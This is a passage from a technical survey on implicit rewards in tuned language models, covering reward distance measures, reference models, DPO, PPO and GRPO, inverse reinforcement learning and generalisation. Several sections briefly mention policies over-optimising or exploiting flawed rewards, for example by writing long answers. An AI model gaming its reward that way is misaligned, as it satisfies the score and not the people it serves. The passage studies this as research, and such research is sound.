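The regret bounds still hold in theory, but they are too loose to be useful. In the three-response example, EPIC's bound is at least 9.6, while the largest possible regret is 0.693. For real text, $K$ is enormous. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. If the sampling model assigns that response a probability of $10^{-60}$, which is ordinary for a few hundred tokens, $K$ is at least $10^{60}$. Uniform sampling would make $K$ far larger, since a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens allows about $10^{1036}$ sequences of 200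 tokens.

The bounds also apply to policies that maximise average reward, but developers train language models with a KL penalty, which makes the scale of the reward matter. Two versions at a distance of zero may therefore still behave quite differently, as the blends of Zephyr-7B at different strengths did.

Centring is no longer a sufficient standard form for conversations. In the earlier example of the broken script, adding 1.386 to the rewards of both replies after the guess made the best policy ask for the error message half as often, yet centring each prompt's rewards makes the two reward functions identical. They remain different in the STARC form above, with the reference model as $\pi$ and no discounting, where asking gets 0.275 under the original rewards and −0.418 under the shifted ones.

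Using it requires a model of how users reply and enough simulated conversations to estimate the future value of each prompt. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*) argue that these requirements undermine the purpose of comparing rewards directly. Their objection doesn't apply to single responses, because the value of a prompt is then just an average over samples.

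### Which responses to sample

The rewards of versions 1 and 2 differ only in how they treat B, so the correlation depends heavily on how often B comes up:

| Source of responses | A | B | C | Correlation | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Version 1 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
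| Version 2 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| A source that mostly gives C | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| A source that gives B once in a million | 0.500 | 0.000001 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Changing the source can produce any correlation between 0 and 1 for the same two models. The last row is worrying because the distance is small, yet someone who optimised version 2's reward without a penalty could end up with a policy that always answers B, which loses all the possible gain under version 1's reward. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because their constants grow as B becomes rarer.

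No source of responses suits every purpose. Sampling from the reference model favours neither version, but rarely produces the behaviour that tuning introduced. Sampling from the versions finds that behaviour, but over-represents responses with high log ratios. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that the average log ratio over a version's own samples is its KL divergence from the reference model. An equal mixture of all three models is a reasonable default, and one can reweight the log ratios to suit a mixture. For rare but serious behaviour, it is better to write the responses by hand and report them separately.

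### Has anyone used these distances on language models?

No published work seems to apply EPIC, DARD or the original STARC metrics to the implicit rewards of two language models, although a short search could easily miss such work.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC to compare a known goal-based reward with the scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. Both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, so the EPIC distance reduces to a plain correlation.

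*Learning from Failures* (2025) reports a measure that it calls STARC for rewards recovered from language models, but its formula differs from the original. It scales and shifts the true reward to fit the recovered one, using one scale and one shift across all outputs, and takes the remaining squared error. A single shift doesn't remove shifts that vary by prompt. A recovered reward that gave every output the same score would also get a perfect distance of zero, because the fit can set the scale to zero and match that score with the shift.

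Researchers have used other measures for explicit reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a new reward model in each of four rounds of RLHF on a small Pythia model. They scaled the rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 and compared them using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. If this measure is applied to the scores alone, the distance between rewards of (ln 2, 0, 0) and (0, ln 2, 0) is zero, because the scores have the same distribution.

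*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for the greatest thing ever in one word and scores every one-token answer, which avoids the sampling problem. It compares reward models by Kendall's τ, which depends only on how the models rank the answers. The rankings all correlated positively, but they differed a lot. The method is attractive for implicit rewards too, although one-word answers show only a small part of a model's preferences.

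It is also unclear how well a small distance predicts practical results. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. But in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which revised reward functions for simulated robots over several rounds, the rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other. This is weaker evidence against EPIC than it seems, because many different rewards can teach a robot the same task.

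### Practical obstacles

A few very unlikely responses can dominate a correlation, because a log ratio has no upper or lower limit. Suppose the example had a fourth response, some garbled text with a reward of −20 in both versions. The correlation would jump from 0.5 to 0.999, although the versions would disagree about B as much as before. Kendall's τ-b, which corrects for ties, would rise only from 0.5 to 0.8. Reporting both measures takes little extra work. Rewards for such unlikely text are also the least reliable, for the same reason as in the teleporting robot example.

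The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so it tends to be larger in magnitude for long responses. If tuning lowered the log probability of every token by 0.02, a 100-token response would have a log ratio of −2 and a 500-token response −10. The log ratios of two versions that shared this shift would correlate strongly, whatever their other differences. It is better to repeat the comparison among responses of similar length, to see whether the correlation remains, than to divide by length. Dividing gives something other than the implicit reward, and a preference for brevity may be real.

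**Tokenisers.** Versions may split text into tokens differently, so the same token number can stand for different text. One therefore has to decode the response to text and retokenise it with each model's own tokeniser. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) compares this method with passing the token numbers directly to a reward model that has a different vocabulary. At the end of one training run, the average reward was 6.850 with retokenising and −0.663 with the token numbers passed directly. Retokenising is still approximate, because a model can write the same text with several token sequences and the usual software counts only one of them.

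**Hidden reasoning.** A reasoning model writes a long working-out $z$ before its answer $y$, so the probability of the answer is a sum over everything it might have thought first:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

One can estimate the sum by sampling many pieces of reasoning and averaging the probability of $y$ after each. This works for answers the model usually gives but fails for others. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.9 after one piece of reasoning in a thousand and $10^{-12}$ after any other. Its true log probability is about −7.0, but 100 samples have a 90% chance of including none of the reasoning that leads to it, and the estimate is then −27.6.

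Treating the reasoning and the answer as one response avoids summing over all the reasoning that could lead to that answer. The log ratio then mostly measures differences in the versions' reasoning, which may not be the comparison one wants.

Developers of closed models usually release neither the log probabilities of arbitrary text nor the reference model. Someone with only sampled text can estimate an answer's probability by counting how often it appears, but an answer with a probability of one in a million requires millions of samples.

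If only the reference model is missing, one can still compute the log ratio between the two versions, but not the correlation between their implicit rewards. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a common workaround that sets the reference probability to 1 and uses each version's log probability as its reward. In the running example, this raises the correlation between versions 1 and 2 from 0.5 to 0.88, because both versions inherit the reference model's preference for A over B and B over C.

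### A baseline of harmless change

A correlation of 0.9 between two versions means little unless one knows what two copies of the same version would score, which isn't necessarily 1. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimate was 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, where the true distance is zero. It was 1.71 between the reward and its exact opposite, so the estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but the first was far too high.

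The same language model weights can give different probabilities depending on the software that runs them. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, in nine configurations on 500 questions and compared the probabilities of the first token of the answer. Seven configurations differed from the high-precision reference in number format, serving software, batch size or the way they computed attention. The table shows four of these. Logits are the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, and total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

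| Configuration | Mean of the largest logit change | Mean total variation | Questions where the most likely token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit format FP16 | 0.033 | 0.0012 | 0.6% |
| 16-bit format BF16 | 0.257 | 0.010 | 1.8% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.974 | 0.036 | 4.4% |
| BF16 with unfused attention | 2.067 | 0.071 | 7.4% |

Running questions in batches of 50 instead of one at a time changed the most likely token for 1% of them. Repeating a run in the same configuration changed nothing, so such a rerun is not an adequate baseline.

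Wu and Xu also prove that, for any reward between $-R$ and $R$, the average reward can change by at most $2R$ times the total variation. For BF16, this limits the change for a single token to about 1% of the reward's range. Over a whole response, the total variation can grow by as much as 0.01 per token, so after 100 tokens the bound allows a change as large as the full range.

The log ratios themselves may be affected more. In one BF16 configuration, 98% of the sampled tokens had a probability between 0.888 and 1.122 times the one the serving software gave them. If the errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.05 per token in log terms. If they are also independent, the standard deviation over a 200-token response is about 0.7, which is about the size of the gap between A and B in version 1. This estimate is probably too high, since later tokens are often nearly certain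 and have smaller errors, but nobody seems to have measured the error for whole responses.

An error of that size in one of two identical copies of a version would reduce the correlation between them from 1 to 0.82 if the version's log ratios had a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt. Training with a small β makes the problem less serious. At β = 0.1, the same gap in reward corresponds to a log ratio of 6.9, far above the noise.

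The sensible baseline is therefore to run one version in two ordinary configurations, put both through the seven steps, and treat the resulting distance as zero. A second training run on the same data gives another, usually larger, baseline. Each kind of prompt should have its own baseline. Across all the FP16 and BF16 configurations with fused attention, the most likely token changed only on the 39 of 500 questions where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Wu and Xu warn that refusals can be near-ties too, in which case changing the number format could alter what the model refuses without any new training.

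## Does the log ratio recover the reward a model was trained on?

The log ratio recovers part of the reward, and how much depends on the training method. One can test this by tuning a model on a known reward and comparing the log ratios with it. The log ratios recover much of the reward after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They are less reliable after DPO, and if training had no penalty for diverging from the reference model, they can even rank a worthless response first.

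### Experts tuned on known rewards

In the most thorough experiment of this kind, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026, *PoEM*) tuned many copies of Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, on one reward each. They call these copies experts. Twenty of the rewards are formulas computed from the text, such as readability, vocabulary diversity or the share of second-person pronouns. Most of the others are scores from published reward models. For the formula rewards, they trained one set of experts with DPO and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to its group. For the reward models, they used PPO.

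If log ratios recover rewards, they should add up like rewards. Suppose two models are trained perfectly from the same reference model with the same β, one on a reward for A and the other on a reward for B. If we add both log ratios to the reference model's log probabilities and normalize, we get, without further training, exactly the policy that training on the sum of the two rewards would produce.

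Hamidieh and colleagues tried the same thing with real models. For a new reward, they scored a few responses to each of several hundred prompts, centred the scores and the experts' log ratios within each prompt, and regressed the scores on the log ratios to get a weight for each expert. The composed policy adds the weighted log ratios to the reference model's log probabilities at every token. They then trained a target policy on the new reward in the usual way and compared it with the composed policy.

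The table shows results for new rewards that were mixtures of the experts' rewards. The reward error is 0 if the composed policy gains as much reward as the target policy, and 1 if it is as far off as the reference model. The relative KL is the divergence of the target policy from the composed policy, divided by its divergence from the reference model, so a value below 1 means the composed policy is closer to the target than the reference model is. All figures are medians.

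| Experts | Mixtures tested | Reward error, fitted weights | Reward error, true weights | Relative KL, true weights | Composition closer than reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on 20 formulas | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO on the same 20 formulas | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO on 4 reward models | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| PPO on helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

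With the reward-model experts, the compositions achieved 0.78 to 1.08 times the gain from real training. With the formula experts, they moved too little, but correcting their strength brought them to between 0.83 and 1.00 times that gain. On maths problems, where one expert had learned correctness and the other brevity, the composition came within 1.3 percentage points of the target policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single expert could be off by 10 percentage points or 88 tokens.

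The DPO experts are the exception. Their compositions earned about as much reward as the target policies, but were usually further from them than the reference model was. Hamidieh and colleagues suspect that training on a fixed set of responses caused this. That is plausible because the DPO loss barely constrains responses outside the preference pairs, so each expert may have changed the probabilities of those responses differently.

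Some of the remaining error comes from the randomness of reinforcement learning. For nine of the GRPO mixtures, target policies were trained a second time with a different random seed. The second run had the same median reward error as the composition, though it was more accurate on six of the nine. Another test used experts tuned on five smaller models to predict the effect of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. On 325 of 347 prompts, the composition was closer to the target policy than a second run on the 8-billion-parameter model was. Two runs on the same reward can therefore end with noticeably different log ratios, which limits how precisely a reward can be read from one of them.

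All these comparisons are between a composed policy and a trained policy. If training distorts every reward in the same way, the composed policy will contain the same distortion and still match the trained one. The most direct check would be the correlation between each expert's log ratio and its own training reward, which the paper does not report.

### Fewer directions than rewards

The closest thing to this check is a measurement by Hamidieh and colleagues of how much the experts' log ratios differ. They computed the effective rank of the log ratios of the 20 GRPO experts, which is roughly the number of independent patterns among them. Two patterns give an effective rank of 2 if they are equally strong, and about 1.4 if they account for 90% and 10% of the variation. The log ratios had about half the effective rank of the rewards.

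If each expert's log ratio equalled its reward divided by β, the two effective ranks would be equal, because the calculation first puts all experts on the same scale. Training must therefore have turned different rewards into similar changes of behaviour.

The ten experts tuned on a varied set of reward models show the same pattern. The log ratios of nine experts explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth expert's log ratio, but the rewards of the nine explained only 50% of the variation in the tenth expert's reward. In a related measurement, the log ratios of nine experts explained less than 30% of the variation in the remaining expert's reward, whichever expert was left out. If the 88% and 30% figures held for the same responses, a typical expert's log ratio could correlate with its own reward at no more than about 0.8. This ceiling is rough because the two measurements used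 different samples and somewhat different methods, and the true correlation could be much lower.

The size of the gap depends on the responses sampled. When the responses came from the ten experts, the effective ranks were 6.09 for the log ratios and 8.00 for the rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the reference model may have only a few directions that are easy to amplify, whatever the reward, or that different rewards may share useful behaviours. Short training could also contribute, since the GRPO experts trained for only 28 steps and may have made only the easiest changes.

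A high correlation between two versions' implicit rewards is therefore not good evidence that the developer trained both on similar rewards, because the training rewards may have differed in ways that did not affect the policies.

The composed policies also did worse on rewards that were not mixtures of the experts' rewards. The median share of the gain was 0.55 to 0.69, depending on the set of experts, when the other experts' log ratios explained the new reward relatively well, and 0.22 to 0.43 otherwise.

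Hamidieh and colleagues list several limitations. They did not study larger models or longer training. Their theory assumes a common reference model, a KL penalty and training that reaches the optimum. Their check on whether a prediction is trustworthy can miss a rare response that exploits the new reward if that response is not in the sample. They also changed only the reward and kept the training prompts fixed, whereas developers usually change both between versions.

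### Recovering a reward from samples alone

Inferring a reward from behaviour is an older problem that robotics researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. A few studies have tried it on language models. Most of their methods need only sampled text, so they could also work on models whose probabilities are unavailable.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick out the tuned model's response to each prompt from a set that also contains several responses from the model before tuning. The network scores each response, and the probability that it picks a given response is proportional to the exponential of that response's score.

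The optimal scores in this game are the log ratios, up to an added constant for each prompt. Suppose the network is given A and B from the running example, where tuning moved A from 0.5 to 0.667 and B from 0.3 to 0.2. If A came from the tuned model and B from the original, the pair has probability 0.667 × 0.3 = 0.2. If B came from the tuned model and A from the original, it has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The odds that A came from the tuned model are therefore two to one, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 2. This is also the gap between the log ratios.

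Beigi and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the reconstructed and the true reward in all their configurations, which leaves at most about a fifth of the variance unexplained. They also trained new policies on the reconstructed reward, and these won close to half of their comparisons with the original tuned models. This is better than the rough ceiling above would allow, but the settings differed. They concentrated on models that had learned to exploit a flawed reward, for instance by writing long answers, and a strong preference of that kind may be easier to recover than the differences between ten reward models.

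They also concede that many rewards can lead to the same policy, and aim only for one that explains the change in behaviour. Their network estimates the log ratio, so it can't do better than the ratio itself in any case.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used PPO to make two small Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, less toxic. The known reward came from a toxicity classifier. They then fitted a new reward to score each tuned model's outputs above those of its original version. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with accuracies of about 84% and 89%, slightly better than the classifier used in training.

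This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method pairs non-toxic outputs from the tuned model with toxic outputs from the original one. The fitted reward could learn to recognise toxicity from how the researchers chose the examples, even if tuning had done nothing. It also outperformed the true reward, which is a warning sign because a faithful copy would make the same mistakes. In a simpler demonstration, where a model completed short sentences with an adjective, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the true reward was only 0.40.

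### Early stopping and the choice of β

Developers usually stop DPO early, before it reaches the optimum that the derivation assumes. When each pair has only one label, the exact optimum does not depend on the reference model, so Hu and colleagues attribute the reference model's influence on real DPO models to limits on training such as early stopping and weight decay. In a toy experiment with three possible responses, they applied the same weight decay to DPO and to RLHF with the true reward. The two resulting policies were nearly the same without weight decay and moved considerably further apart as it increased.

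Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect of β by running DPO on two open models with 7 billion parameters, using about 64,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had scored. The table shows the results for one of the models, Tulu 2. The middle columns give the share of held-out pairs in which the better response had the higher implicit reward, or the higher probability under the tuned policy. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

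| β | Implicit reward ranks pair correctly | Policy ranks pair correctly | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.3% | 46.2% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 77.8% | 48.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 76.6% | 53.6% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 75.8% | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 75.0% | 68.0% | Degenerate output |

With perfect training, β times the log ratio would be the same in every row. The first column of percentages fits this, as it hardly changes over a twentyfold range of β. But that column depends only on which response scores higher, so it does not show whether the gaps between scores stay the same size. The policy changes a great deal. At β = 0.1 it gives the better response the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs, and at β = 0.005 the model is unusable, although its implicit reward still ranks three out of four pairs correctly.

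Liu and colleagues also replaced the usual reference model with two more capable ones. A stronger reference model could improve the result, but only if it was similar to the model being trained. Training with a stronger reference model puts that model in the denominator of the score, so log ratios against the starting model will contain the error from using the wrong reference model, as in case (d) earlier.

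### Probability that moves to other responses

DPO can widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected response while making both less probable, as it did for the Reddit summaries in *From r to Q*. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred responses lose probability even though training steadily lowers the loss. This can happen even with a single prompt and one-token responses. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

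Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products. The preferred response is "No" and the rejected one is "Never". The reference model gives "No", "Never" and "Yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Tuning changes these to 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55, so the log ratios are −0.41, −1.79 and 1.70. "No" leads "Never" by 1.39, so at β = 1 the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22 and training looks successful. But "Yes" now has the highest implicit reward of the three, although no labeller saw it.

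A response's probability can fall even as the implicit reward moves towards the labellers' reward. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a small training step raises a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons than the current policy implies, and lowers it if it wins fewer. For example, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons will lose probability if the policy implies 75%.

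The effect also appears on test data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that both the preferred and the rejected responses are much less likely under a fine-tuned model after DPO than before. It identifies similarity in meaning between the two responses in a pair as an important cause. This complicates comparisons between versions, because pairs of similar responses are also the ones that could reveal fine differences in preference.

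### Training that discards the scale

Some training methods discard the size of the reward before it can affect the policy. GRPO, in its standard form, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt, so rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0 for three responses lead to the same update as rewards of 10, 0 and 0. The DPO experts in *PoEM* also lost the scale, because a formula chose the winner of every pair without error, and such choices depend only on the order of the rewards.

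This is why the formula experts needed a correction for strength. If two experts' log ratios are uncorrelated and equally large, their average is only 0.71 times as large as either one, because they partly cancel. A policy trained directly on the averaged reward moves as far from the reference model as a single expert does, since the training method rescales its reward too. So the composition has to be made 1.41 times stronger to match it. In the experiments, the factor was 1.29 for one mixture of two rewards and 2.00 for one mixture of eight.

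The PPO experts needed no such correction, because PPO kept the scale of the reward and included the KL penalty. For the other two methods, the size of the log ratios does not indicate how strongly the original reward favoured anything. GRPO also rescales separately for each prompt, so the sizes of gaps cannot be compared across prompts either.

### Reinforcement learning without a fixed reference model

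The log ratio is the right quantity for recovering the reward only if the training objective penalised distance from the reference model. Some methods use an entropy bonus instead. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. This formula doesn't include the reference model, so the reward is $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a constant for each prompt.

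With rewards of ln 2, 0 and 0 and $\alpha = 1$, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing by the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives log ratios of 0, −0.18 and 0.22. C has the highest log ratio, although its reward is zero, because the reference model gave it the lowest probability.

Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO, a popular variant of DPO that uses no reference model, from the same objective. SimPO scores a response by its log probability divided by its length, so that is the score to examine in a model tuned with SimPO.

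They also used the entropy bonus for reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, every model with the bonus over-optimised, meaning it raised its reward model score without writing better summaries. Lower learning rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the entropy bonus was not what kept training stable. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between model sizes may be noise. An over-optimised policy has learned the flaws of its reward model, so its log probabilities may still carry some information about that reward model but very little about human preferences.

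Other developers keep a KL penalty but measure it from the latest version of the policy instead of a fixed reference model. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method of this kind used to train Kimi K1.5 and K2. An exact update requires the normaliser $Z(x)$, which is hard to estimate reliably from a few samples, so the method uses the average reward in place of $\beta \log Z(x)$.

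This changes the answer even with unlimited samples. Xu and colleagues prove that the method in effect adds a further penalty on large changes in probability, which is especially noticeable when the average reward is low. The method made training more stable than standard GRPO in their maths experiments, but it breaks the simple relation between the log ratio and the reward.

On a maths problem where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with β = 0.1, one exact step makes β times the log ratio 1 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Solving the equation from Xu and colleagues instead gives a gap of 0.33 if the model was right 10% of the time before the step, and 0.57 if it was right half the time. The reward is the same in both cases, but the implicit reward would make it look as if the model puts less weight on correctness on harder problems.

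### Models that go through several stages

Developers now commonly tune a model in several stages, for example supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The log ratios of the stages add up, as for any sequence of versions, but they measure different things. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so its log ratio only measures how much the model has moved towards the example responses. A DPO stage contributes an approximate reward divided by its own β. The contribution of a reinforcement learning stage depends on whether training penalized the model for moving away from a reference model, and on which reference model it used.

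The log ratio can have the wrong sign when a training stage has no KL penalty. Suppose the developer first tunes the reference model into version 1, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.667, 0.2 and 0.133. The next stage uses the same reward, ln 2 for A and zero for the others, with an entropy bonus of weight 1 and no KL penalty. Its best policy is again 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, whatever model it starts from. The log ratios of this policy to version 1 are −0.29 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.63 for C, so A appears to be penalized even though it is the only response with a positive reward.

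Someone who has the models from before and after each training stage, and knows how the developer trained them, can pick the right formula for each stage. The log ratio is right for a stage with a KL penalty to a known reference model, and the log probability is right for a stage with an entropy bonus. For a stage with neither, the best policy always gives the highest-reward response, so the log ratio mostly reflects how long training ran. Someone who has only the first and last models gets a single number per response and cannot divide it among the stages.

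## Do implicit rewards hold up on responses not seen in training?

Implicit rewards hold up only partly on responses not seen in training. When the wording of responses changes, an implicit reward is usually less accurate than an explicit reward model trained on the same data. When the subject changes, for example from general chat to code, the implicit reward has sometimes been more accurate.

### Accuracy and the early comparisons

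Researchers usually measure how well an implicit reward generalizes by its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. A tie counts as half a success, so a reward that scores every response the same gets 50%. Adding a prompt-dependent constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change its accuracy. When labellers disagree, the highest possible accuracy is below 100%. If they choose A over B two times in three, even their true reward is right on only 67% of such pairs.

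Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made an early comparison of implicit and explicit reward models. They trained each of three open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on one of three preference datasets, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model. The datasets were votes from Chatbot Arena, human choices between an assistant's responses (HH-RLHF), and pairs that GPT-4 rated (UltraFeedback). They then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

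On held-out pairs from the training dataset, implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate, at 76.7% and 76.6% respectively, averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set. On the other datasets, both fell by more than ten points, to 63.5% and 66.3%. Lin and colleagues put the implicit reward's shortfall at 3% on average and 7% at most over their five settings. The explicit reward was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data, against 52% on familiar data. Changing the dataset lowered accuracy much more than using the implicit reward did, and the implicit reward was sometimes better. With Gemma 2B trained on the Chatbot Arena votes, it was about a point more accurate on two of the five other datasets.

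Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time between training and testing. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, which the same labellers had judged. In another they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new responses from Llama 3 8B. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests.

The shortfall matters when developers use a reward to label new data. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to pick the best and worst of eight new responses per prompt, and ran two more rounds of DPO on the resulting pairs. The win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval test of instruction following rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

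*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning, as one of three earlier studies in which implicit rewards tended to generalise worse than explicit ones. When Lin and colleagues ran their Gemma 2B models on RewardBench, the implicit reward averaged 63.8% after training on UltraFeedback and the explicit reward 69.4%. After training on HH-RLHF, the figures were 61.6% and 68.5%. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored higher, at 60.1% against 56.3%.

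### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Lin and colleagues showed that there was a gap but not what caused it. Razin and colleagues looked for the cause by training both kinds of reward on the same data, with the same loss and from the same starting network, so the two differed only in how they computed the score.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings often have similar representations. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the whole response by one list of weights to get a score. An implicit reward uses the language model's ordinary output layer, which has a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary.

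Suppose training takes one small step on a pair with a preferred response $y_p$ and a rejected response $y_r$. To keep the calculation simple, Razin and colleagues assume that the step changes only the last layer. The explicit reward of some other response $y$ then changes in proportion to

$$\langle h(y),\; h(y_p) - h(y_r)\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation and the brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. So $y$ gains if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Which words it contains makes no difference beyond that.

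For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from $y$ and one from a training response. The inner product of the representations just before the two tokens still appears, but a coefficient multiplies it. For a token $a$ in $y$ and a token $b$ in the training response, with preceding texts $c_a$ and $c_b$, the coefficient is

$$\mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a \mid c_b) - \pi(b \mid c_a) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid c_a)\,\pi(v \mid c_b),$$

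where the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. If they are identical, the coefficient is positive. If they differ, it can be negative, and it is most likely to be negative when each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place. This is typically the case for synonyms.

In a simple example, a prompt has four one-word responses, "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never", to which the language model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the only training pair, "Yes" is preferred to "No". The explicit model represents "Yes" as (1, 0), "Sure" as (0.9, 0.2), "No" as (−1, 0) and "Never" as (−0.9, 0.2). The table shows the direction and relative size of the changes after one small training step. The two columns have different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

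| Response | In the training pair? | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Preferred | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Sure | No | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| No | Rejected | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Never | No | −0.2 | −1.8 |

The explicit reward of "Sure" rises almost as much as that of "Yes", but its implicit reward falls by exactly as much as that of "Never", even though the two words have opposite meanings. This happens because the step changes only the rows of weights for "Yes" and "No". "Yes" gains more probability than "No" loses, so "Sure" and "Never" must lose probability to keep the total at one. If "No" had been more probable than "Yes" at the start, the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" would have risen instead.

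Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses. The implicit reward has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in the training data, however long training continues, because the two tokens' rewards stay equal. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly at least every pair that a certain dividing line, fitted to the training representations, ranks correctly. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well the original network represents meaning.

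The proof covers only the case where everything below the last layer is frozen. When all the layers are trained, a training step on "Yes" can also change how the network treats "Sure". Razin and colleagues therefore trained whole networks in their experiments.

### Experiments with changed wording

In a small controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that express agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". After training on 80 prompts, both implicit and explicit rewards ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, such as "My response would be absolutely" against "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward models kept 100% accuracy, but the implicit rewards fell to about 2% on both new and training prompts.

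An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so training had systematically pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The result was similar for four small models and several values of β and the learning rate. But the training data contained only eight different responses, which makes it very easy to fit the pairs by their words alone. Ordinary preference data are much more varied.

The larger experiment used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested them on seven sets of pairs. These were the ordinary UltraFeedback test set, three copies of it in which GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and three sets containing maths or code. Each model was trained with three random seeds, giving 18 comparisons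 per test set. Accuracies within one percentage point of each other counted as a tie.

| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 | 2 | 0 |
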